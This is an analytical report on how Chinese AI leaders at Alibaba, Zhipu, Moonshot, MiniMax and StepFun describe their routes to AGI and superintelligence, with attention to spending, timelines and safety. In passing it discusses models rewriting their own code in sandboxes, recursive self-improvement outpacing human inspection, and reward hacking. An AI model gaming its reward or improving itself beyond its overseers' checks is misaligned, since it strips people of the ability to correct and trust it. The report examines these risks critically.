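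Alibaba also counted a chip-design experiment as self-improvement. The model received the specification for a bus module, a component that carries data within a chip. The model worked for more than 60 hours and used design tools over 10,000 times. Alibaba wrote that this "reduced chip area by 42%", but *阿里的蒸汽机时代*, TMTPost's commentary on the conference, specifies that the figure applies to one module. The experiment improved a circuit rather than the model, although better chips could help train better models later. TMTPost adds that all these results come from Alibaba and need more outside verification.

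Wu's roadmap depends on improvement speeding up. Alibaba announced only the first and last scores from the 33 rounds, which aren't enough to show whether improvement sped up.

Alibaba is also planning larger models, which Wu presented as a step towards ASI. Qwen 4 is already in training, and the company plans to give Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 between 5 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. That is roughly two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion.

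### The arithmetic of "machine thinking"

In the 2026 speech, Wu said that "machine thinking" amounts to less than 3% of all human thinking today and will eventually reach 1,000 times the amount of human thinking. These figures imply an increase of more than 33,000-fold. Wu put it at "at least tens of thousands of times", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

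Mint (2026) reported his prediction that machines would do 99.9% of all thinking. This is the first forecast in another form. If machines do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, their share is 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9%.

The 99.9% figure appears to come from an analogy. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) quotes Wu as saying that machines already do 99.9% of physical work, and that he expects them to do the same share of thinking. But thinking has no common unit like the joule, which engineers can use to measure the work of both a crane and a labourer. If we count tokens, a model that writes ten pages and gets the answer wrong has done more thinking than one that answers correctly in a line. If we count finished tasks, we have to decide how to weigh different kinds, such as expense reports and mathematical proofs.

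TMTPost notes that Alibaba hasn't published a method behind the figure and that nobody can convert it directly into tokens. It treats the figure as a strategic assumption about the size of the market, and Li also takes it to indicate how much room the industry has to grow.

Wu gave reasons to expect strong demand. Human experts are few and take years to train, so fields such as rare disease research lack people. A single user could also ask for something as large as a spacecraft and leave thousands of agents to divide up the work, so demand wouldn't depend on population size. These are reasons to expect large growth, but not to expect growth of 1,000 times rather than 10 times or a million times.

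Wu doesn't appear to have given a date for the 33,000-fold rise. It would take about 15 doublings, or around two and a half to four years at the rate of token growth he cited in 2025. The wording also varies between accounts. In the English press release, Wu describes what would follow "if" machine thinking reached that level, while Lianhe Zaobao has him saying in Chinese that it *will*.

### What Alibaba would sell

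Alibaba sells AI models, chips and cloud computing, so it makes money when people use AI. Each stage of the roadmap would need more of all three, and Alibaba could profit greatly from the second stage even if the third never came. In 2025 Wu called tokens the electricity of the future and predicted that the world might have only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms able to supply them. In 2026 he compared chips to generators and the cloud to the grid. He has also imagined that every person might one day have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them.

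Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about US$52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 32 billion yuan a quarter on average. Its capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan, according to TMTPost. That is more than twice the average, although the group's total may include spending outside the plan.

In the same quarter, Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45% to 48.4 billion yuan, but the group's free cash flow was negative 44.7 billion yuan, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure. In August, Alibaba raised about US$10.2 billion by issuing new shares in Hong Kong.

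Wu has set targets for 2032 as part of this vision. In the 2025 speech he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy as in 2022. A year later he aimed for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity, which outsiders can check more easily because it is an absolute figure. He presented no calculation of how much computing ASI would require. He did say that the industry's demand "far outpaces our supply capabilities", which is an ordinary commercial reason to build more data centres.

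TMTPost raises the opposite possibility, that businesses won't find enough work for the machines and Alibaba will be left with underused data centres that lose value and drain its cash.

### An optimistic answer about coexistence

Near the end of the 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own, and said Alibaba was optimistic. He said programmers could already give AI an instruction and have it build a system overnight. In future, he said, AI could multiply the output of ten hours' work tenfold or even a hundredfold. He added that earlier leaps in productivity had always created new demand.

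This answers a question about productivity. Wu didn't discuss how anyone would correct or stop a system that redesigns itself, and he didn't mention misuse or any team or budget for safety. In his second stage, people set the goals that agents pursue, but he didn't say who would set them in the third. The translation that accompanies Afra's column leaves out both the question about coexistence and the statement of optimism, so readers couldn't tell from it that Wu had raised the subject.

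Wu had been no more worried in 2024, when he presented AI's eventual control of the digital world as an opportunity. In Wuzhen he named no dangers, though he hoped for a "secure" future in his closing sentence.

In reports of the 2026 speech, he comes closer to discussing social risk but is still cheerful. He said that machine intelligence would not replace human intelligence. He argued that the camera had not ended painting but had encouraged Impressionism and abstract art, and that the Industrial Revolution had freed people from heavy labour and given rise to widespread sport. He said machines would likewise take over the heavy tasks and leave people time, creativity and the enjoyment of beauty. He does not explain in any of the reports how people would earn a living if machines did 99.9% of the thinking.

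李 also reports that Wu wanted AI to align with human culture, aesthetics and values. Wu probably meant that AI should interact more naturally with people, because he was explaining why models should understand voices, images and facial expressions. In AI safety, by contrast, "alignment" usually means making a system pursue what people intend.

Alibaba's leaders were franker about disruption during a March 2026 visit to a school that the company funds. Jack Ma said that AI's impact on society was greater than people had imagined and that nobody was well enough prepared, according to World Journal's *馬雲：AI讓教育降低死記硬背 孩子更多時間學藝術和運動*. Wu said that curiosity, empathy and physical strength would distinguish people from machines, and that sport would matter more once AI had replaced mental work. He also described machines as passive because only people act out of curiosity. Passive machines would be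 easier to control, but that description is hard to reconcile with a roadmap in which AI acts by itself and searches for its own flaws.

Alibaba treats control of AI agents as a product feature. It sells a platform called AgentCore that manages agents' permissions and records what they do. Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, said companies need security and control, among other things, before they can use agents widely. But in the published accounts of the self-improvement runs, the only check on the model's work is whether its data improved performance.

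Wu did not mention any finding that would make Alibaba slow down. He named supply shortages as the limit on expansion, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development. Alibaba has made formal safety pledges, but Wu doesn't seem to have promoted them in his keynotes.

### Belief in ASI, or cloud marketing?

Afra took the 2025 speech as a sign of real change because Chinese technology executives usually talk about AI as a practical tool for industry and rarely about machines surpassing people. Wu was also an unlikely person to promote superintelligence, since he was known to be reserved and made few public appearances. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) called his 2024 words "aspirational" and the 2025 plan a "concrete roadmap backed by aggressive action". That is a fair description of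 the data centre plans, but the roadmap to ASI was much less concrete because its last stage had no date or method.

The introduction to Afra's column attributed the new tone mainly to the stock market, and added that Alibaba's strong research team gave its leaders every financial incentive to promote such a story. *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI Native*, by the market research firm Forrester, acknowledges that ASI may be distant and focuses on what it considers a practical approach to cloud infrastructure, model platforms and expansion abroad. Even Afra thought Wu had borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley, and Afra had recently met founders in China who were still waiting to copy Silicon Valley's next breakthrough.

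Wu can believe in ASI and also know that the idea helps sell computing. We can't tell from his spending which matters more to him, because demand for today's AI could justify the data centres. The self-improvement work is somewhat better evidence of belief, since Alibaba used its flagship model and named ASI as the goal, but any AI company would want a cheaper way to produce training data. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, puts more weight on adoption than on a race to AGI. In the 2026 press release, he spoke of productivity and "value creation" and didn't mention superintelligence.

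## Zhipu's internal letters and AGI levels

Zhipu has described its route to AGI with a five-level scale devised by OpenAI, while Eddie Wu of Alibaba divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. Zhipu's leaders differ on what lies at the top of the scale. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, spoke cautiously about superintelligence in September 2025. Less than ten months later, Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist, wrote to staff that anything short of the top would be failure.

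### A ladder borrowed from OpenAI

In TechNode's account of a talk at BEYOND Expo 2025, a technology fair, Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, aligned the company with OpenAI's roadmap, which runs from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. He credited the scale to OpenAI and, in that account, added no level of Zhipu's own. Kilnam Chon, a computer scientist, lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations.

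Tang's letter of 11 July 2026, *The Giant Wave Has Arrived* (巨浪已来), has no numbered levels, but several of its aims resemble OpenAI's. Neither he nor Zhang Fan says which level Zhipu has reached, so the last column below is a judgement about GLM-5.2, a model it released in June 2026.

| OpenAI's level | What the AI can do | Closest idea in Tang's letter | Does GLM-5.2 fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
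| 1. Chatbots | Hold a conversation | Instant question-answering, which he wants to go beyond | Yes |
| 2. Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level | Machines that "understand" and "reason" | Partly; it depends on which problems count |
| 3. Agents | Take actions for a user | Tasks that last weeks, months or years | Yes, at least in coding |
| 4. Innovators | Help with invention | Original knowledge on the level of relativity | Only if helping an engineer counts |
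| 5. Organizations | Do the work of a whole organization | A "fully automated company" | No |

Level 3 fits GLM-5.2 best. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* credits the model with strong results in coding, long tasks, tool use and collaboration between agents. But level 3 sets no minimum for how long an agent must work alone or how often it must succeed. Level 4 is even less precise, since a model that fixes an engineer's code has arguably helped with an invention, though this is a far smaller achievement than discovering relativity.

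Tang also puts the steps in a different order. He expects the automated company on the way to AGI and original discovery only at the final stage, whereas OpenAI ranks innovators below organizations. The scale that Zhang Fan described therefore clearly draws on OpenAI's, but it is much less clear that Tang's plan does.

In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says that AGI has been Zhipu's goal since its first day and that "we have our own definition of it", but he doesn't give the definition in that answer. He then describes one common view, that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities.

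Tang's definition is far more demanding. He writes that AGI is the sum of all human intelligence rather than the intelligence of one genius, and that the only test is whether it can create original knowledge on the level of relativity. Most people would call such a system superintelligent. A machine as capable as an average office worker could pass the test Zhang mentioned but fall far short of Tang's.

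Zhipu's product documents use the term "AGI" more loosely than either man does. *GLM 5*, the model card for the earlier GLM-5, presents scaling as a way to improve the "intelligence efficiency" of AGI, as though AGI already existed. The term makes more sense here as a name for general-purpose models.

### Zhang Peng's forecast for 2030

In September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. A week later, when Zhipu released GLM-4.6 on 30 September, Zhang Peng objected that the concept was too vague to tie to a date, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. He thought that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while "likely still falling far short in many areas".

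The objection is sound, but Zhang is predicting very little. Machines have surpassed people in some areas for decades, and in the Geopolitechs interview Zhang discusses Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion. To test his forecast, we would need to know which areas he meant.

He has a historical reason for caution. He told the interviewer that optimists in the early decades of AI had promised general intelligence within 20 years, and that disappointment over what the methods could do led to the first "AI winter", a period when funding dried up. He still thinks people can probably achieve AGI if they define it sensibly, and that the main question is how long it will take.

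### The listing-day letter

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and Tang released a letter to staff the same day. According to TechNode, he promised that GLM-5 would come soon and announced X-Lab, a unit that would explore new model architectures and new "cognitive paradigms", incubate new projects and possibly work on hardware. Two days later he gave a keynote at a Tsinghua forum that Zhipu co-hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

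The letter's technical argument was fairly modest. Tang wrote that the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, was showing its limits in handling long texts, memory and updating a model after training. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026) reports that he saw a need for new structures and new ways of scaling. Zhipu soon released the model it had promised. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), published in February, describes a move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes software and the model writes it, to "agentic engineering", in which the model handles more of the engineering.

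DeepSeek influenced that direction. Tang said at an event that DeepSeek's R1 had more or less ended the exploration of chat as a paradigm, and that Zhipu had then bet on coding and reasoning, according to 36Kr, the Chinese business outlet that published his July letter. Zhang Fan had also welcomed DeepSeek's rise, saying it increased interest in the whole market.

### The Touch High Plan and its four engines

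In July Tang announced the "Touch High Plan" (摸高计划), which he described as a strategic investment over the next two years. It would aim at the "next high ground" of AGI instead of short-term income from applications. Liang Wenfeng practises similar commercial restraint at DeepSeek. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean commentary, took the plan to mean that AGI was two years away, but Tang gave a timeline only for the investment.

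Tang names four "engines" of research, the first of which is long-horizon tasks. He wants a model that learns, works and remembers throughout a project, and that can break a goal such as designing a new cancer drug into thousands of subtasks. This would require a new memory architecture, which he says Zhipu will develop. It would also require very high reliability. If a model got each of 1,000 subtasks right 99.9% of the time and couldn't repair its mistakes, it would finish the project without an error only about 37% of the time.

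The second engine is autonomous agent systems. Zhipu would build a "society" of thousands of agents with different skills and personalities that would debate, check each other's code and allocate resources around the clock. Tang says this depends on memory, continual learning and a model's ability to judge its own work, and he believes all three problems are gradually disappearing. He thinks that long inputs and document search already come close to memory, and that frequent new versions of a model come close to continual learning.

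Liang considers continual learning unsolved, but he and Tang may mean different things by the term. Monthly model releases could add general knowledge without covering how a specific office runs. Tang's optimism is also hard to reconcile with his own first engine, since he wouldn't need a new memory architecture if longer inputs had nearly solved the problem.

"Fully self training" is the third engine and the closest to recursive self-improvement. Tang argues that good human data is running out, so Zhipu should use computing power to produce synthetic data and have AI systems compete with one another to create knowledge. He also wants a system to rewrite its own code inside a secure, isolated sandbox, so that the physical limits of human engineers no longer constrain its evolution. This would take a lot of computing power, and Tang suspects that foreign companies are planning clusters of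 one or two million chips for this purpose. He doesn't say how many chips Zhipu would use. It would also require a reliable way to judge results. The rules of Go determine which program won, but two models can't establish whether an untested drug works just by debating it.

The fourth engine is "extreme safety governance", and Tang writes that it is the one he most wants to stress.

Beyond these goals, Tang expects AI to learn what "I" means, then to touch on human emotion and finally consciousness, on the way to superintelligence. He gives no argument for that order. For ASI, he relies on a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. By his account, even if no single model ever surpassed a person, the number of running AGI systems could grow tenfold a year and reach 100 million in five years, which implies a start of about 1,000. The systems would share one underlying "brain" and copy experience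 freely. Tang treats such a group as equivalent to ASI, though copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

### What Tang says about safety

TechNode and TMTPost mention no safety work in their reports on the January letter, although short news items could easily have left it out. The July letter has a full passage on safety. Tang rejects safety patches added to a finished model and wants to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms. He doesn't explain how to do this, or which axiom should take precedence when a law conflicts with an ethical principle. He also writes that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy, so his idea of safety includes obedience to the state.

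The rest goes well beyond content rules. Zhipu plans to put resources on the order of ten billion (百亿级) into mechanistic interpretability, which means tracing a model's decisions to its internal workings. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) also identifies this as a major safety direction. Interpretability addresses control risk, because people who understood why a model acted could more easily notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Tang also mentions preventing misuse.

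Safety is the only one of the four engines for which Tang gives a figure, but the figure is hard to interpret. OhmyNews reports it as ten billion yuan, but Tang doesn't name a currency, and "resources" could include computing power. If he meant yuan, the figure would equal about a third of what Zhipu raised from investors that month, an extraordinary amount for one branch of safety research.

Tang cites foreign companies that delayed the full release of their most advanced models because of the risks. He concludes that work on superintelligence and on aligning it must advance together. Taken literally, this would require Zhipu to slow down whenever alignment fell behind. He doesn't draw that conclusion, and elsewhere in the letter he writes that speed matters most. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety in 2024, but Tang doesn't say in the letter what would make the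 company stop.

His third and fourth engines also conflict. A sandbox limits what a system can reach while it rewrites itself, but somebody still has to inspect the result before it leaves, and engineers will struggle to do that properly if the system improves faster than they can work. Tang appears to have become more explicit about this since. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

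Tang offers openness as a further safeguard. He argues that real safety comes from wide participation and oversight, not technical barriers, and Zhipu lets anyone download GLM-5.2 and use it commercially. Outsiders can find faults that a company misses, but Zhipu can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can retrain it. OhmyNews argues that users couldn't remove values built in deeply enough, but nobody has shown this for the method Tang proposes. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, points out that Tang also made his case at an awkward time, because Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models.

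### Why the tone changed

Zhang's and Tang's statements differ partly because Zhang was answering a question about when ASI would arrive, while Tang was telling people what to aim for. Tang's line, which The Standard translates as "Anything short of the summit is failure", sets a goal without predicting success. Both men could believe that Zhipu should try for the summit and that nobody will reach it by 2030.

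The company's finances had also changed. In September 2025 Zhipu was preparing to list and had just launched a coding subscription to bring in more revenue. It listed in January, selling shares at HK$116.2 each. On 13 July, two days after the letter, it completed a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). That sale raised more than seven times as much as the listing, from about half as many shares. Tang could afford to put off short-term income, which Zhang could not have done a year before.

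The share price also gave Tang a reason to talk about the summit. 36Kr reported that Zhipu's model platform had annualised revenue of 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026, and the company's market value in mid-July was roughly 400 times that. Investors at that price are paying for earnings they expect far in the future. Some early shareholders had been free to sell since 8 July, so Tang needed to give them a reason to stay. The buyers of the new shares had presumably agreed their price before the letter came out, so he probably didn't write it to win them over.

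Competition probably affected the timing. Yan Junjie of MiniMax had published his own letter about going "all in" on AGI the day before, according to a report on Webull.

Technical progress explains the plan's content better than its tone. Zhipu's focus on coding had succeeded, and platform revenue had grown 60-fold in a year. 36Kr says that GLM-5.2 matched or beat leading American models on several core measures. After success with agents that write software, longer tasks and self-training are natural next steps. That success doesn't show that AGI as Tang defines it is any closer, because writing good code is far from producing a new theory of physics. Of the three reasons, money seems to have mattered most, since it is the one that made a two-year retreat from short-term income practical.

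### An internal letter for outsiders

Tang addressed the July letter to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners" who care about the future of AI. 36Kr published the full text that evening, and Bloomberg had reviewed it by the next day. Whoever passed it on, Tang must have expected outsiders to read it, unlike Liang at his investor meeting.

The letter contains little that could embarrass Zhipu. In January, Tang had admitted that the company was still weak in native multimodality, meaning a single model built from the start to handle text, images and sound. NetEase later reported that he had promised such a model within months, and noted that Moonshot and Alibaba already had theirs. Tang's July letter doesn't mention the weakness, though a frank letter to researchers about the next two years probably would have.

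It is therefore good evidence of the position Tang wants staff, investors and officials to associate with Zhipu, but not of his private doubts or any argument inside the company. Outsiders can check part of it, because by July 2028 Zhipu should be able to say how much it spent on interpretability, in which currency, and what its researchers found.

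## Founders' interviews at Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), the founder of Moonshot, has been explaining his route to AGI since 2024, first in long interviews and more recently in conference talks. He owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's main Chinese company, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), so his account comes close to company policy, as Liang Wenfeng's does at DeepSeek. Yan Junjie of MiniMax starts instead with the people who will use AGI, and Jiang Daxin of StepFun starts with what a model must learn to see.

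### Yang Zhilin on turning energy into intelligence

In March 2026 Yang told the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, that building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence. According to *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* (Li, 2026), he called scaling the foundation of all past progress in AI. Scaling means giving a model more computing power, data and parameters in the expectation that it will improve. But Yang argued that simply adding power isn't enough, and that companies are really competing over how efficiently they turn it into intelligence.

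He named three ways to improve the conversion. The first is token efficiency, or how much a model learns from each piece of training data. Moonshot replaced Adam, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with a newer one called Muon. Yang said at a Tsinghua forum in January that this doubled token efficiency, according to ChinaTalk. Good data is running short, and doubling token efficiency is in effect like having twice as much of it.

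The second is long context. A model's context is the material it can take in at once, including its own earlier work. Yang argued in January that the Transformer beats an older design, the LSTM, mainly on long inputs. He considers handling long inputs the ability agents need most. An agent that searches, writes code and checks the result has to keep a record of what it has tried. Moonshot's K2 model could make two to three hundred tool calls in one task.

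The third is agent swarms, in which many agents divide up a job. Yang expects them to bring an exponential leap in ability. In a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference a week before the Zhongguancun speech, he said that multiplying the gains from all three would take models far beyond their present level (Li, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*). The gains multiply only if each one helps with the same problem, and adding agents won't help if they all misunderstand the goal.

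Yang also thinks the industry has treated some old designs as settled for too long. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Moonshot's "attention residuals" let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all the layers before it. Yang described this as rotating the attention mechanism by 90 degrees, so it works across the depth of the network as well as along the text. Elon Musk praised the idea, and Yang told China Daily (*Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*) that Moonshot was exploring further changes to the core architecture.

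The outline of this plan is at least two years old. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a collection of English translations, includes a February 2024 conversation with the publication Overseas Unicorn in which Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord. He said the next generation would have to unplug the data cord and keep producing intelligence from electricity alone, by generating its own training data.

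At the time, he was even more certain about context length. He described the history of language models as a series of increasingly long inputs, from 5 words in an early system to several hundred thousand in 2024. With a context of a billion, he said, "today's problems will cease to be problems". His claim remains untested, since Moonshot's K3 model, released in July 2026, has a context of one million tokens, a thousandth of that length.

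It also conflicts with Liang's view of what AI lacks. Yang expected models to keep a user's whole history with them in context, which would replace fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. An AI office worker could then find out who Xiao Wang is by rereading old messages. That would work for a company that keeps good records, but Liang thinks nobody can supply complete context.

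### Kimi K3 and a change of mind on open weights

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and its overall ability is close to that of the leading closed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). A city government has an interest in praising a local company, but O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026), from the American press, reports that the model took the US technology industry by surprise.

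K3 follows Yang's programme closely, with its great size, long context and focus on complex tasks such as software engineering. The decision to release it openly fits less well with his earlier statements. In February 2024 he told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and would remain so, because talent and money concentrate in closed development. He said it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. Two years later, his Zhongguancun speech was titled "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the limits of intelligence".

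He may have changed his mind after watching DeepSeek. His old reasoning could also still hold, since he expected companies to openly release models that come close to the leading ones without passing them.

The AI Corner newsletter's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* introduces Yang as the head of the lab behind K3, but the interview it summarises is about K2, the previous generation. Its quotations read like machine translation, with Anthropic's Claude appearing once as "Cloud", so they are useful for his opinions but not for his exact wording.

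### A direction with a three-year forecast

In that K2 interview, Yang says AGI may be a direction rather than a level that someone reaches overnight. He argues that models already beat 99% of people at competition mathematics and programming, and that other abilities will arrive one by one. He also compares research to climbing a snowy mountain that he hopes has no summit. Tang Jie of Zhipu uses the same comparison, but his goal is to reach the summit.

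Yang had been more definite in February 2024. He told Tencent News that Moonshot had two milestones to reach: a single model that unifies text, images and other kinds of data, and AI that keeps improving without human data. He expected both within two to three years, "possibly faster", and "some degree of AGI" within three. That forecast period ends in February 2027, but the forecast will be difficult to prove wrong because "some degree" could describe today's coding agents. In November 2024, he told reporters that AGI was still at an early stage, with reasoning not strong enough and interaction not rich enough.

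He mentioned recursive self-improvement almost in passing, when asked how many talented people Moonshot needed. He answered that AGI doesn't take many, and that models at the level of a future GPT-6 could "completely self-improve". He said AI wouldn't break through the limits of human ability until then. Like Liang, he treated this as good news about staffing and research, and didn't say who would check the results.

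Yang puts more emphasis on revenue than Liang does. He told Overseas Unicorn that his ideal AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times what Moonshot had raised by then. No investor would provide that much at once, so the business would have to start funding the research. He expected to charge by the task, as an outsourcing firm does, and to sell advertising. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of the same interview, sums up his ideal as OpenAI's idealism about technology combined with ByteDance's approach to business.

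Yang also wanted customers because he predicted that the data they generate would eventually improve AI more than a larger base model could. He predicted, too, that a company that didn't care enough about users might never reach AGI. Yang called both AGI and the product ends in themselves, whereas Liang regards chatbots as by-products of the research.

National goals barely feature in the 2024 interviews. When Tencent News asked Yang if he wanted to build "the Chinese OpenAI", he said he didn't want to build "China's" anything, because true AGI would be global. In March 2026 he spoke to China Daily, a state newspaper, about Chinese firms driving structural change in AI. China's role in AI is a natural subject for both the Zhongguancun Forum and state media, so the shift may owe as much to the setting as to his beliefs.

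### What Yang says when someone asks about danger

Most of Yang's remarks about risk are answers to direct questions. When Tencent News asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who warns that AI could escape human control, Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would go. The interviewer then asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ran the largest AI company in the world. Yang said the preconditions for thinking about that were missing, but that Moonshot was willing to work with others and to put more safety measures in its models. He did not name a specific measure, team or budget. When asked what he would least like to see AGI do, he said he was optimistic.

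When Overseas Unicorn pointed out that Anthropic emphasises understanding how models reach their decisions, Yang said this was really a matter of trust. He said a model that hardly ever made things up would not need to explain itself, because everything it said would be correct. His answer deals with factual errors but doesn't address control risk, since a model could give accurate answers and still pursue a goal its makers never intended. Tang, by contrast, has promised to spend heavily on interpretability.

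In the K2 interview, Yang concedes that nobody can say AI poses no risk, though he doesn't think it will destroy civilisation. He expects it to take over most creative work in time and leave people experience and love, and he says society will need years to adjust to new ways of earning a living. He also mentions reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the job. AI safety researchers worry about this a good deal, but Yang raises it as a problem in managing employees.

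Near the end of his Tsinghua keynote in January 2026, Yang raised the subject of fear himself by quoting a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer he quoted was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This is an argument against stopping development, but it doesn't cover milder restraint, such as delaying a model to test it. Kimi's answer is also poor evidence on whether development should continue, since Moonshot trained the chatbot.

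### Yan Junjie and Jiang Daxin

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰), who wrote in July 2026 about going "all in" on AGI, has reportedly described it as a product that ordinary people should use every day. That matches MiniMax's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", and he presented the same theme at WAIC in 2025. He therefore favours models that are cheap to run and open for others to use. His description covers who should get AGI but not how capable it has to be, so a system could reach a billion people and still fall short of what Yang or Tang means by the term.

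Yan appears to disagree with the younger Yang about users. In a January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reportedly said that better models lead to better products, but more users don't necessarily lead to better models. If he is right, MiniMax's large user base will help pay for AGI without bringing it much closer. MiniMax began releasing open weights for its main language models around the time the interview was published.

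Jiang Daxin (姜大昕), a former Microsoft executive, has reportedly laid out a route with a fixed order:

1. Separate models learn to handle language, images or sound.
2. One model takes in several of these together.
3. The same model learns both to understand images and video and to generate them.
4. It becomes a world model.
5. AGI follows.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A model that can describe a video of a falling cup may only have learned which words go with the picture. If it can also generate the next few seconds correctly, it has probably learned something about how cups fall. But a video can look right and still break the laws of physics, so convincing video alone wouldn't prove that step four had begun.

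Liang leaves world models and video out of his plan, and Yang's position is somewhere between Liang's and Jiang's. Yang's February 2024 milestones included a unified world model, but that November he said reasoning sets AI's upper limit and matters far more than interaction, in which he included vision. StepFun has a commercial reason to prefer Jiang's order, because it reportedly supplies phone and car makers, whose products have cameras and microphones.

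These accounts of Yan and Jiang are secondhand, so anyone quoting either man should check the Chinese interviews. Short reports also tend to leave out passing remarks, so these accounts can't show whether either man brought up dangers without being asked.

| | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Jiang Daxin, StepFun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of AGI | A direction, with abilities arriving one by one | A product that everyone can use | The stage that follows a world model |
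| Missing ingredient | More efficient learning, longer context, better agents | Faster technical progress at lower cost | One model that both understands and generates what it sees |
| Timeline | "Some degree of AGI" by early 2027, as forecast in 2024 | Unclear | A fixed order; dates unclear |
| Place of revenue | Products are an end in themselves and pay for research | Better models should bring better products | Sales to makers of phones and cars |
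| Danger | Mostly when asked | Unclear | Unclear |

### Startups that narrowed their aims

Baichuan and 01.AI also talked about AGI when they started in 2023, and both narrowed their plans in early 2025. In January, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, reportedly said it would stop training the largest models, which he thought only big companies could afford. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and the company turned to business software. In April, Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, reportedly wrote to staff that the company had tried to do too many things and would concentrate on medicine.

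Wang could say he hadn't given up on AGI, because he had long argued that a machine able to do a doctor's whole job would count as AGI. Lee's change went further, because a company that doesn't train frontier models depends on others to reach AGI first.

Moonshot also narrowed its work, earlier than 01.AI did. Yang told reporters in November 2024 that he had decided around February or March to cut other products and concentrate on Kimi. He said running three businesses at once would have made Moonshot a small copy of a big company, and a larger staff would have killed innovation. Yang made these cuts to protect Moonshot's research, whereas 01.AI gave up its most expensive research to protect its business. By Yang's estimate of what AGI would cost, most startups would eventually face the same choice as Lee.

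### The Tsinghua forum and Lin Junyang's 20%

Yang gave his keynote at AGI-Next, the forum that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted on 10 January 2026. Other speakers included Tang Jie; Lin Junyang (林俊旸), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Tencent. Yang didn't take part in the panel discussion afterwards.

*AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that the speakers broadly agreed that chatbots were reaching their limits and that agents came next. They differed on how AI would advance. Tang said he was very confident that 2026 would bring a new paradigm, perhaps in memory or continual learning. Lin said AI was progressing in a straight line and only felt exponential, because a small gain in coding can produce a lot of value. He thought convincing memory was at least a year away,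 since systems that recalled past events and kept using his name didn't seem very smart.

Yao argued that AI had already begun teaching itself in narrow settings, citing Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. He thought the harder problem was imagining what a self-learning system would have to do to convince people if a company announced one in 2027. It might have to make money as a trader or solve an open scientific problem, but nobody on the panel chose a test.

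Lin offered something like a definition of AGI. He said people who use the term are really talking about the long tail, the countless unusual problems that each affect few people. In his view, a user who has searched everywhere and found nobody to help should be able to get an answer from AI. This describes a useful product better than it describes a human-level mind, but it is more concrete than most definitions because a company could collect such problems and count how many its model solves.

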